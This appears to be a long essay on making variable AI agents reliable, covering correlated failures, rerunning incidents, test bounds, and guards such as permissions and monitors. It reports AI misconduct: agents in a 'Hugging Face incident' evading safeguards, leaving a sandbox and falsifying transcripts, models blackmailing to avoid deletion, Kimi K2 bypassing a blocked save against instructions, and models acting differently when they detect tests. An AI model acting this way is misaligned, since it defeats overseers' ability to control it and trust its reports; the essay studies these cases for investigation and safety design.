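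A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't account for an agent that studies the safeguards and changes its behaviour to avoid them. All four patterns can occur without such an agent. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to get past a check they believed was in place, so a company can't safely assume that its safeguards will face only ordinary variation.

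### When separate programs fail together

The table of drifting controls assumes that each safeguard misses flaws independently of the others. If they all miss the same flaws, far more get through. When supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the results. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption of independence. (Leveson is the same engineer who later criticised Safety-II.)

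The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

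But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given how often each program failed, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. The students came from two universities, but all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. For example, some students who needed to test whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the ways they can. Knight and Leveson blame this on a poor grasp of geometry rather than on the specification.

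Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The original conclusion applied to one small program. Knight and Leveson had concluded that a system that uses voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that voting never works.

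Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of those 115 expected coincidences come from one program that failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. The comparison therefore probably understates how closely the other programs' failures matched.

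The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Using different agent systems made identical failures only a little less common. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

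Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which produced more than half of all failures by individual programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, presumably because at least two programs in most of them shared the circle mistake. Each combination of agent, model and language wrote only one program, so the study doesn't show how much repeated runs of the same agent would differ.

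### Shared errors between language models

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

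*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared larger sets of models and found that two models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. Some of this agreement arises because the models are related, as when one is based on another. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models may agree more on wrong answers partly because the questions they still miss have an unusually tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

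These shared errors limit what a company can gain by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That conclusion is too strong, because with 15 models and only a few options, at least one model will often be right by guessing.

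### Varied runs and shared blind spots

A model can give different outputs on every run and still make mistakes that its reviewer won't catch. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the agent makes a mistake on task $x$ in any one run, and $r(x)$ the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake on that task. Even if chance affects the two separately on each task, the share of runs in which a mistake gets through is

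$$E[a\,r] = E[a]\,E[r] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,r)$$

where $E$ is the average over all tasks. The first term is what a manager would expect from multiplying the two average rates. The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Agent makes a mistake | Reviewer misses a mistake | Mistake gets through |
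|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Tricky | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| All tasks | 100% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the averages suggests that 0.85% of runs would end in an undetected mistake, but the true figure is nearly five times as high because the agent and the reviewer are both weak on tricky tasks. On those tasks, sampling makes the agent about as inconsistent as it can be, with half of its runs right and half wrong. This inconsistency doesn't help the reviewer, who sees only one run and misses most of the mistakes.

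Two outputs can also look different but share the same error. For example, an agent might write the circle test in several styles and calculate the wrong circle in all of them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer or monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks, though they did not measure this. The shared errors on exam questions and in the missile program make the idea plausible. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face incident, because some of the agents involved ran on the same model.

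Knight and Leveson doubted that chance would produce enough diversity to remove shared faults from software. They noted that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to eliminate them or make them rarer. For an AI reviewer, the search could begin by testing it on the agent's own mistakes instead of mistakes spread evenly over all tasks. In the example, this test would show that the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's mistakes, not 12.5%.

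## What is gained by making AI runs repeatable?

A company whose refund agent has overpaid a customer will want to know whether the agent would do it again. "Repeatable" can mean that the agent is deterministic, so it gives the same output every time it gets the same input. It can also mean that a run is replayable, because the company has kept enough of a record to go through it again or restart it partway. Neither property makes the agent correct. An agent that tells every customer they have 14 days to return a parcel, when the policy allows 30, is deterministic but wrong. An agent that samples at a high temperature may vary its output and still be right nearly every time, and the company can replay any run it recorded in full.

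### Debugging, regression tests and audits

Making runs repeatable mainly helps engineers. If a fault appears on one run in fifty, an engineer learns very little from seeing ten good runs after an attempted repair, because ten good runs were 82% likely even without the repair. If the fault appears every time for a given input, the engineer can check whether the repair worked for that input with one run.

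A regression test repeats old tasks after a change to check that whatever used to work still does. Suppose a company's agent starts refusing refunds in the same week that the company changed its prompt, tools and model. For such cases, Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy decoding or fixed seeds, with recorded tool results, so that engineers can reverse one change at a time and see which one caused the refusals. Somebody still has to judge whether a changed output is worse, because any edit to the prompt changes the model's scores for the next token, and the same seed may then produce different wording that is just as good. Hydari and Iqbal add that these settings are for diagnosis, and that a deterministic test doesn't show that the agent will behave the same way in production.

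An audit depends more on a complete log of the run than on the run being deterministic. If a customer disputes a refusal, an auditor can use the log to see what led to it, however random the run was. But the agent must not be able to alter the log. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### One question asked 10,000 times

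Suppose 10,000 customers ask a company's AI agent, in the same words, how long they have to return a parcel, and each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The company should expect about 100 wrong answers, and will almost always get between 70 and 130. If it fixes the seed, the agent in effect draws one answer and gives it to everybody, so there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

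| | New draw for each customer | One draw for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no wrong answers | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 wrong answers | practically zero | 1% |
| If there are wrong answers, chance of finding one by checking a single answer | 1% | 100% |
| The same, by checking 100 answers | 63% | 100% |

An answer that is the same on every run is much easier to test, since a clerk who compares it with the company's policy once has checked it for everyone who asks in the same words. But if nobody checks, a fixed error may last longer than scattered ones, because customers who compare notes will find that they all heard the same thing. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay on Thinking Machines Lab's work, argues that users notice mistakes more readily when they vary, while people come to expect a constant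 mistake. The essay gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, and semantic entropy relies on the same kind of disagreement between answers. The essay also notes that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, is more useful to an attacker if it works every time.

Suppose 10,000 customers ask an AI the same question, and it answers wrongly 1% of the time. If its runs vary, about 100 customers get a wrong answer. If its runs are repeatable, everyone gets the same answer, and there is a 1% chance that it is wrong for all 10,000. The expected cost is $2,000 in both cases if each wrong answer costs the company $20 in goodwill. But harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of errors. A company that can apologise to 100 customers may not survive a lawsuit from 10,000. It would then prefer the scattered errors, unless it can check the repeatable answer before customers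 see it.

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) differs from fixing a seed because it favours the answer that the model gives most often, as a majority vote does. It would probably remove the errors in this example, but make every answer wrong on a question that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

Real customers word the same question differently. Suppose they use 500 wordings, with 20 customers using each, and every wording has a fixed answer with a 1% chance of being wrong. The company should expect five bad wordings and therefore 100 misled customers, the same number as if each reply had a separate 1% chance of being wrong. The errors now depend on irrelevant differences in wording instead of chance. A customer who repeats the question gets the same reply and may take this as a sign of reliability, while a tester who approved one wording has learnt little about the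 other 499. Software that removes the effect of batching would not make the answers less sensitive to wording.

### Why a single failed run can mislead

Investigators usually begin with a run that went wrong. Suppose a customer wrote angrily about a lost parcel worth $40, and the agent refunded $400. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the customer was upset and that it should settle the matter quickly. An investigator would naturally conclude that the agent gives in to angry customers.

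But the investigator is reading this run only because it failed. If the agent would have made the same remark in most other runs of this case and then paid the right amount, the remark doesn't explain the overpayment. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) isn't enough to show what caused a decision. The same prompt can lead to many chains of thought, and an investigator needs to see how the outcome varies among them.

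An investigator can start an AI model from the same state as often as necessary, because the model carries nothing over from earlier runs unless the software supplies it. People who investigate human accidents have only one case to study. They can't return Leveson's nurse to the moment before the operation, with the same memories and the same belief about who gives the drug, and watch what she does 200 times. They can question her, but by then she knows what happened to the patient. A pilot can repeat an emergency in a simulator but will remember the first attempt.

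### Rerunning the case

The investigator restores the agent's inputs as they were just before the refund, including its instructions, the conversation, the tool results and any files, and uses the same model version and settings. The investigator also replaces the payment system with a copy so that no real money moves. The investigator then runs the agent many times, with a new random seed each time because the original seed would at best reproduce the original run, and counts how often the agent pays $400.

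Next, the investigator changes one condition, keeps everything else the same and repeats the count. In this invented case, the two possible causes are the customer's anger and the order record, which showed only a total of $400 for ten parcels, although just one was missing.

| Condition | Runs | Refunds of $400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Same complaint, politely worded | 200 | 58 | 29% |
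| Order record also shows the price of each parcel | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to nine percentage points between two sets of 200 runs with rates near 30%. The anger therefore had little or no effect, while the order record clearly mattered. Five runs of each version would not have been enough to show this, because five runs of the unchanged case would have included no overpayments about 17% of the time.

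If the agent never overpaid in 200 reruns, its true rate of overpayment would probably be below 1.5%, and the original overpayment may have been bad luck. Even so, rare errors add up over many cases, and the investigator would need thousands of runs to learn whether a repair had reduced a rate as low as 0.5%.

Restarting a run from different points can show where it went wrong. If the overpayment happens in 30% of runs restarted from the customer's message, but in 95% of those restarted just after the agent wrote "amount due: $400", then that line made the overpayment almost certain. METR used a simple form of this method in 2024 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some failed runs, the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its reasoning supported. METR resampled that action until the jump disappeared, then let the run continue, to estimate how much such errors hurt the agent's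 performance.

However, there may be no single turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked out 40 chains of thought in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the reasoning, and ran the model 100 times from there. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. An investigator looking for one bad step in such a run might blame whichever sentence looked worst.

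A fully deterministic agent would be less informative in all these tests. It would overpay in all 200 reruns of the recorded case, and the investigator would have to vary the wording to find out whether the failure was common or specific to one message. For an experiment on how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues deliberately chose a model whose answers varied, because resampling depends on variation. An investigator needs a repeatable starting point, but random variation after that point is useful.

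### Stated reasons and tested causes

Reruns have cast doubt on some explanations that models give for their own behaviour. In one well-known test, an agent facing deletion has the chance to blackmail an executive over an affair. Models sometimes write that their survival comes before other ethical considerations, which makes self-preservation look like the motive. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, removed one sentence at a time, and regenerated the rest 100 times. Because models often repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, they also kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared.

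Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. This is good evidence that they weren't causing the decision, at least in these models. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more, but that explains less, because a plan to send a threatening email is already close to blackmail.

Changing the prompt can reveal causes that the reasoning doesn't mention. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar blackmail test in which the instructions told Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. *Why did my model do that* examined why Kimi K2.5 sometimes exposed wrongdoing in a test with a funding email. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect on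 the model's behaviour, although ethics wasn't the motive it cited most often.

How an investigator makes a change also affects the result. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect, because the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the model's own doubts would have made no difference.

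In a fuller investigation, also reported in the Alignment Forum post, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors that blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block against its instructions instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. To test whether the amount of work explained the workarounds, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workarounds became steadily rarer. When asked what somebody else should do in the same position, the model never recommended leaving the errors, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

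*Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigations of model behaviour, describes a test of whether a model that cheated knew the developer would disapprove. The researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating. They accept that this is weak evidence of innocence, because the model may have recognised the test or failed to see how the choice could help it. Nobody can check the model's true motive directly in such a case, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

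Investigators can automate much of this work. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Thirty responses are enough to reveal large effects but would usually miss a rare behaviour.

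Karvonen and colleagues also tested tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent with these tools predicted the effects of edits no better than one with only the transcript. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, so the tools may do better on complicated ones. Until somebody shows that they do, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on such tools as suggestive. This makes reruns more important.

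### What can prevent a rerun

Investigators can restore only the parts of an AI run that were saved. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigation may require, including all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, the exact model version, the temperature and seed, and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. Public incident databases rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, and contain almost none of this information.

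Developers may not keep the inputs and outputs needed to repeat a run for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Short storage protects people's privacy, but if a harm is discovered after two months, the run that led to it may be impossible to repeat. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard storage period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for risky uses such as financial decisions.

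An agent's tools may also behave differently in a rerun. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when the service limits its requests. If an investigator reruns the case when the service isn't limiting requests, the look-up works and the agent gives good advice, so the original failure could look like chance variation in the model's output. Replaying saved tool results solves this only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a different call, the investigator has to guess what the tool would have returned. The Alignment Forum post suggests having a language model simulate the results, but the simulation may be wrong.

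The model involved in an incident may no longer be available, and a company that rents a model can't restore one its provider has withdrawn. Testing a successor shows what would happen now but not why the incident occurred. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers, in serious cases, to give investigators secure access to the version involved.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are being evaluated has affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A restored case starts from a real conversation, but a copied payment system that responds oddly could still reveal the test. If the agent then doesn't repeat the harmful act, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the act was rare or the agent avoided it because it suspected a test.

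Incidents with many agents are even harder to repeat. Somebody could restore one of the agents from the Hugging Face incident with the messages it had received, but they wouldn't have the other agents' replies to anything new it sent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have done something more severe under different circumstances. Investigators can't answer that from the saved transcripts without new runs. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

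Outsiders also need access to the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually can't share users' private conversations with independent researchers, so the most informative evidence often stays with the company that built the model.

### Rerunning work that went well

Successful runs can be repeated too. Suppose the company takes 100 refunds that came out right and runs each case 50 times. In 95 cases the agent always pays correctly, but in the other five it overpays on about one run in five. The agent got those five right by luck the first time, and nobody would have looked at them because they caused no incident. Under Safety-II, investigators are supposed to study ordinary work for this kind of reason, but Verhagen and colleagues found that hospitals already had too little time for it. A computer can rerun an AI agent's cases, though a person or a checker still has to judge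 the results.

Rerunning successful cases can also address Leveson's worry about habits like her nurse's, which are safe only while conditions stay the same. If the refund company changes its policy on opened goods, it can rerun last month's correctly decided cases under the new policy and see which of the agent's habits no longer work, before any customer is affected.

OpenAI does something similar when it changes the model instead of the policy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next response. OpenAI then searches the responses for new kinds of failure and estimates how often each kind will occur. After release, it can compare these estimates with real use. Most of these conversations presumably went well the first time,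 so they show how the new model behaves in ordinary use, unlike tests written to provoke failures. But the method replaces only one response, and in a long agent run a different action would have changed what followed.

Failures can also be reused as tests. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures it observed into evaluations. It reported that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made its behaviour safer in production. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that an incident can be worth rerunning long after the investigation ends.

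Rerunning an AI agent reproduces only the agent's part of the work. Suppose an agent calculates refunds, and a clerk corrects the amounts before paying them without telling anyone. The company's accounts will show correct refunds, while the reruns will show overpayments that no customer received. Someone would have to watch the clerk work to find out why the two differ.

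## How can a variable AI system be made reliable?

A company that wants to rely on an AI refund agent whose outputs vary can measure how often the agent fails, limit the damage from any one failure, and let the outputs vary where this helps. The company will probably have to do all three, because testing can't rule out very rare failures, and limits cover only what their designers foresaw.

### Failure rate per request

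The failure rate per request is the share of requests on which the agent fails. Reliability engineers have long used similar measures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) choose the measure according to how the system is used. Failures per hour suit a system that controls something continuously, while the probability of failure on demand suits a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong. A refund agent is more like the shutdown system because it handles separate requests.

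*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such measures for AI and applies its framework to status data from services such as OpenAI's. Status data mainly show whether a service was running, so somebody still has to judge whether an agent's decisions were right.

An agent's failure rate depends on how it is used, so the test cases have to represent that use. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of simple requests and on 5% of requests about partly delivered orders, and 2% of real requests are of the second kind. Its failure rate in use is then about 0.2%. A tester who wrote equal numbers of both kinds would report 2.55%, and one who forgot about partly delivered orders would report 0.1%. Drawing test cases at random from the company's recent requests avoids both mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini knew of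 no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent passes all $n$ of its test runs. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

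For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the number of runs needed by more than half:

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
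|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A clean test says less about the future than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

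$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. If the refund agent has passed 30,000 runs, it has only an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without a failure, and about a 3% chance of completing the next million without one.

### What invalidates the bound

The bound applies only to the version that the company tested. If the provider updates the model or the company edits its prompt, the old runs are evidence about an agent that is no longer in use. Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault can do. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A company that edits its prompt every week would need 30,000 new runs a week to keep claiming a failure rate below one in 10,000.

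The requests the agent receives also change over time. More parcels go missing at Christmas, and a new product may bring new kinds of complaint. Fraudsters are a worse problem because they look for requests that make the agent fail. An agent that fails on one ordinary request in 10,000 may fail nearly every time for someone who has found a message that triggers the failure.

The runs must be independent too. Suppose a tester runs 300 requests 100 times each and sees no failures. If failures occur at random across runs, the tester has 30,000 independent results. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the tester has only 300, and the bound is one in 100. Real agents fall in between. To estimate the overall failure rate on a fixed budget, a tester should use a new request for each run. Repeated runs are more useful for finding requests that the agent occasionally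 fails.

Finally, a clean result means only that the judge saw no failures. A judge who misses half of them doubles the bound to $6/n$.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers sometimes expose electronic parts to unusual heat, voltage or vibration to reveal faults quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models. The method involves sending the same prompts many times, and can add stress by raising the sampling temperature or changing the wording.

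In the main experiment, Broadwater used 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five in each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Four models first took an ordinary test, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero. They then gave 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled every answer. The paper looks most closely at two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Google:

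| Result at temperature zero | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the ordinary test (maximum 1) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failures per 100,000 answers, counting only harmful ones | 1,262 | 5,361 |
| The same, adding answers that don't clearly refuse | 1,715 | 19,504 |
| The same, adding gibberish | 7,821 | 19,504 |

Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on what counts as a failure. A company therefore has to define failure before comparing models.

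Broadwater concludes that ordinary tests can hide large differences in reliability. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because asking each question 100 times instead of three should make the average more precise without raising or lowering it. By the paper's scoring, which gives half a point for an unclear refusal, Gemma's 9,000 answers would average about 0.88, well below the 0.978 it scored on the ordinary test. That gap is too wide to be chance, so the two tests presumably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge scored the answers. Repetition did reveal prompts that models fail only occasionally, as all four models handled fewer prompts without a failure in the longer test.

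The rates also apply only to prompts like these, most of which ask for something harmful, so a company whose customers ask about parcels shouldn't expect 19,504 failures per 100,000 requests. And since the 9,000 answers come from only 90 prompts, about 3% of such prompts could still fail every time even if none of the answers had failed.

Raising the temperature hardly changed the failure rates of three models, but GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature zero were labelled gibberish, a category that included repetitive nonsense. GPT-OSS may have fallen into the loops that Pipis and colleagues found in reasoning models at low temperatures, in which case reducing its variability made it less reliable.

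The method is cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of collecting and judging 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers each. The method's estimates improved little beyond 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

### How far testing can go

For the most serious risks, no feasible test is long enough to show that a system is sufficiently reliable. Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

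Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because each repair tends to achieve less than the last. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

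In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. But such tests still leave doubt about the test equipment and about whatever decides whether each result is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, because what a test can show depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

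Doubt about whether outputs are judged correctly is particularly serious for AI agents. A company could run its refund agent three million times, but clerks couldn't check that many decisions. If a language model checks them instead, the claim that the agent is reliable is only as trustworthy as that model's judgement.

Aircraft makers get past the limits of testing by examining how a system works. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, $n$ hours without failure by themselves give an even chance of another $n$, but they make another $10n$ likely if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults. They think engineers can't reach such confidence in a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are too opaque. Some researchers hope to develop AI with guaranteed safety, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider speculative. They would instead trust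 the model as little as possible and rely on simpler parts around it.

### Simple guards around a complex component

A guard is a separate component that checks a system while it runs and steps in when a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of an unmanned aircraft that AI steers within a permitted block of airspace. The guard uses an ordinary navigation system to track the aircraft's position and an ordinary guidance system to turn it back at the boundary. The aircraft stays inside unless the guard fails, however erratically the AI flies. Engineers can analyse the guard thoroughly because it is simple.

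This works only when the guard can observe what it needs without AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and the car usually relies on machine learning for that. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. In the last six seconds before the crash, its software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and something else, and never determined her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this car combined its sensors particularly poorly, but they know of no way to prove that better methods are safe.

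A simple guard may also be crude. Radar-based emergency braking needs no machine learning, but it can brake when nothing is wrong, and it doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a more sophisticated guard that acts earlier, so that the simple one rarely has to act.

Even a perfect guard enforces only the limits somebody wrote down. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met the safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor. With a guard in place, a company can shift some of its concern from what the agent will do to whether the limits are right.

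### Permissions and reversible actions

Permissions limit what an agent can do. If the refund agent can propose a payment but has no access to the payment system, no output it happens to produce can pay the wrong customer. But the restriction works only if the software enforcing it works. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the public internet before the Hugging Face incident, and some of them found a way out.

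Making the agent's permitted actions reversible limits the harm they can do. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. When a train develops a fault and stops, passengers arrive late, but the railway can take the train out of service and recover. Similarly, holding a refund in the company's account for 24 hours gives a clerk time to cancel it.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. In AISI's July tests, the alarm came three days after the agents went out of bounds, so a 24-hour delay would not have helped. Some actions, such as answering a waiting customer, also can't be delayed or undone without defeating their purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby add that recovery is the wrong strategy when a failure would be irreversible or too severe to accept even once.

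### Which parts of a refund may vary

Suppose a customer who ordered ten parcels writes that one is missing. The agent reads the message and the order, then returns the number of the missing item, a reason from a fixed list, and a draft letter. An ordinary program carries out the remaining steps.

| Part of the work | May it vary? | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and order of the letter | yes | the agent |
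| Questions to the customer | yes | the agent |
| Item and reason | only with the facts | three separate drafts must agree |
| Amount | only with the item and reason | the program looks up the price paid |
| Payment | no | the program allows one refund per item, waits 24 hours, and sends amounts over $200 to a clerk |

An agent with this design could not have made the earlier mistake of refunding $400 for a $40 parcel, because it never states an amount. It could still pick the wrong item from the ten, which would cost the company at most the price of that item.

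Requiring three drafts to agree catches most random errors. If each draft names the right item 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in 86% of cases and name the same wrong item in at most about one case in 8,000. The other 14% of cases go to a clerk, which adds substantial work. As with voting, a mistake that all three drafts share still gets through.

The letter also needs some control, because the customer may hold the company to a promise such as "We will refund your whole order." The program can insert the amount and reject any draft that contains a different figure, but it can't detect every promise made in words. A second language model might detect more of them, though nobody could analyse it as thoroughly as a simple guard. A safer design puts the decision in a fixed paragraph and lets the agent write the rest, so it can still apologise at length to one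 customer and be brief with another.

These checks protect the company's money better than they protect the customer, because an agent that wrongly refuses a refund passes all of them. The agent should therefore tell every customer it refuses how to reach a clerk, and the company should count how many refusals the clerks reverse.

The design also reduces how much testing the agent needs. Without limits, a single mistake could cost any amount, so the company might want to show that the agent fails on fewer than one request in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the limits keep the average mistake to perhaps $40, mistakes on 1% of 10,000 requests would cost $4,000, which the company may accept. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes only about 300 clean runs. The program needs stricter testing than the agent, but it has only a few rules, and an engineer can test each one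 at its limits.

### Stopping an agent partway

A check on each action can miss a danger that builds up over several actions. For example, a household robot can safely turn on the stove or go to the front door for a parcel, but turning on the stove and then staying at the door too long is dangerous.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a monitor that predicts trouble from past runs. The monitor reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts leads to another. In the example, when the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. From many such figures, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will stay safe, and it steps in when this falls below a threshold.

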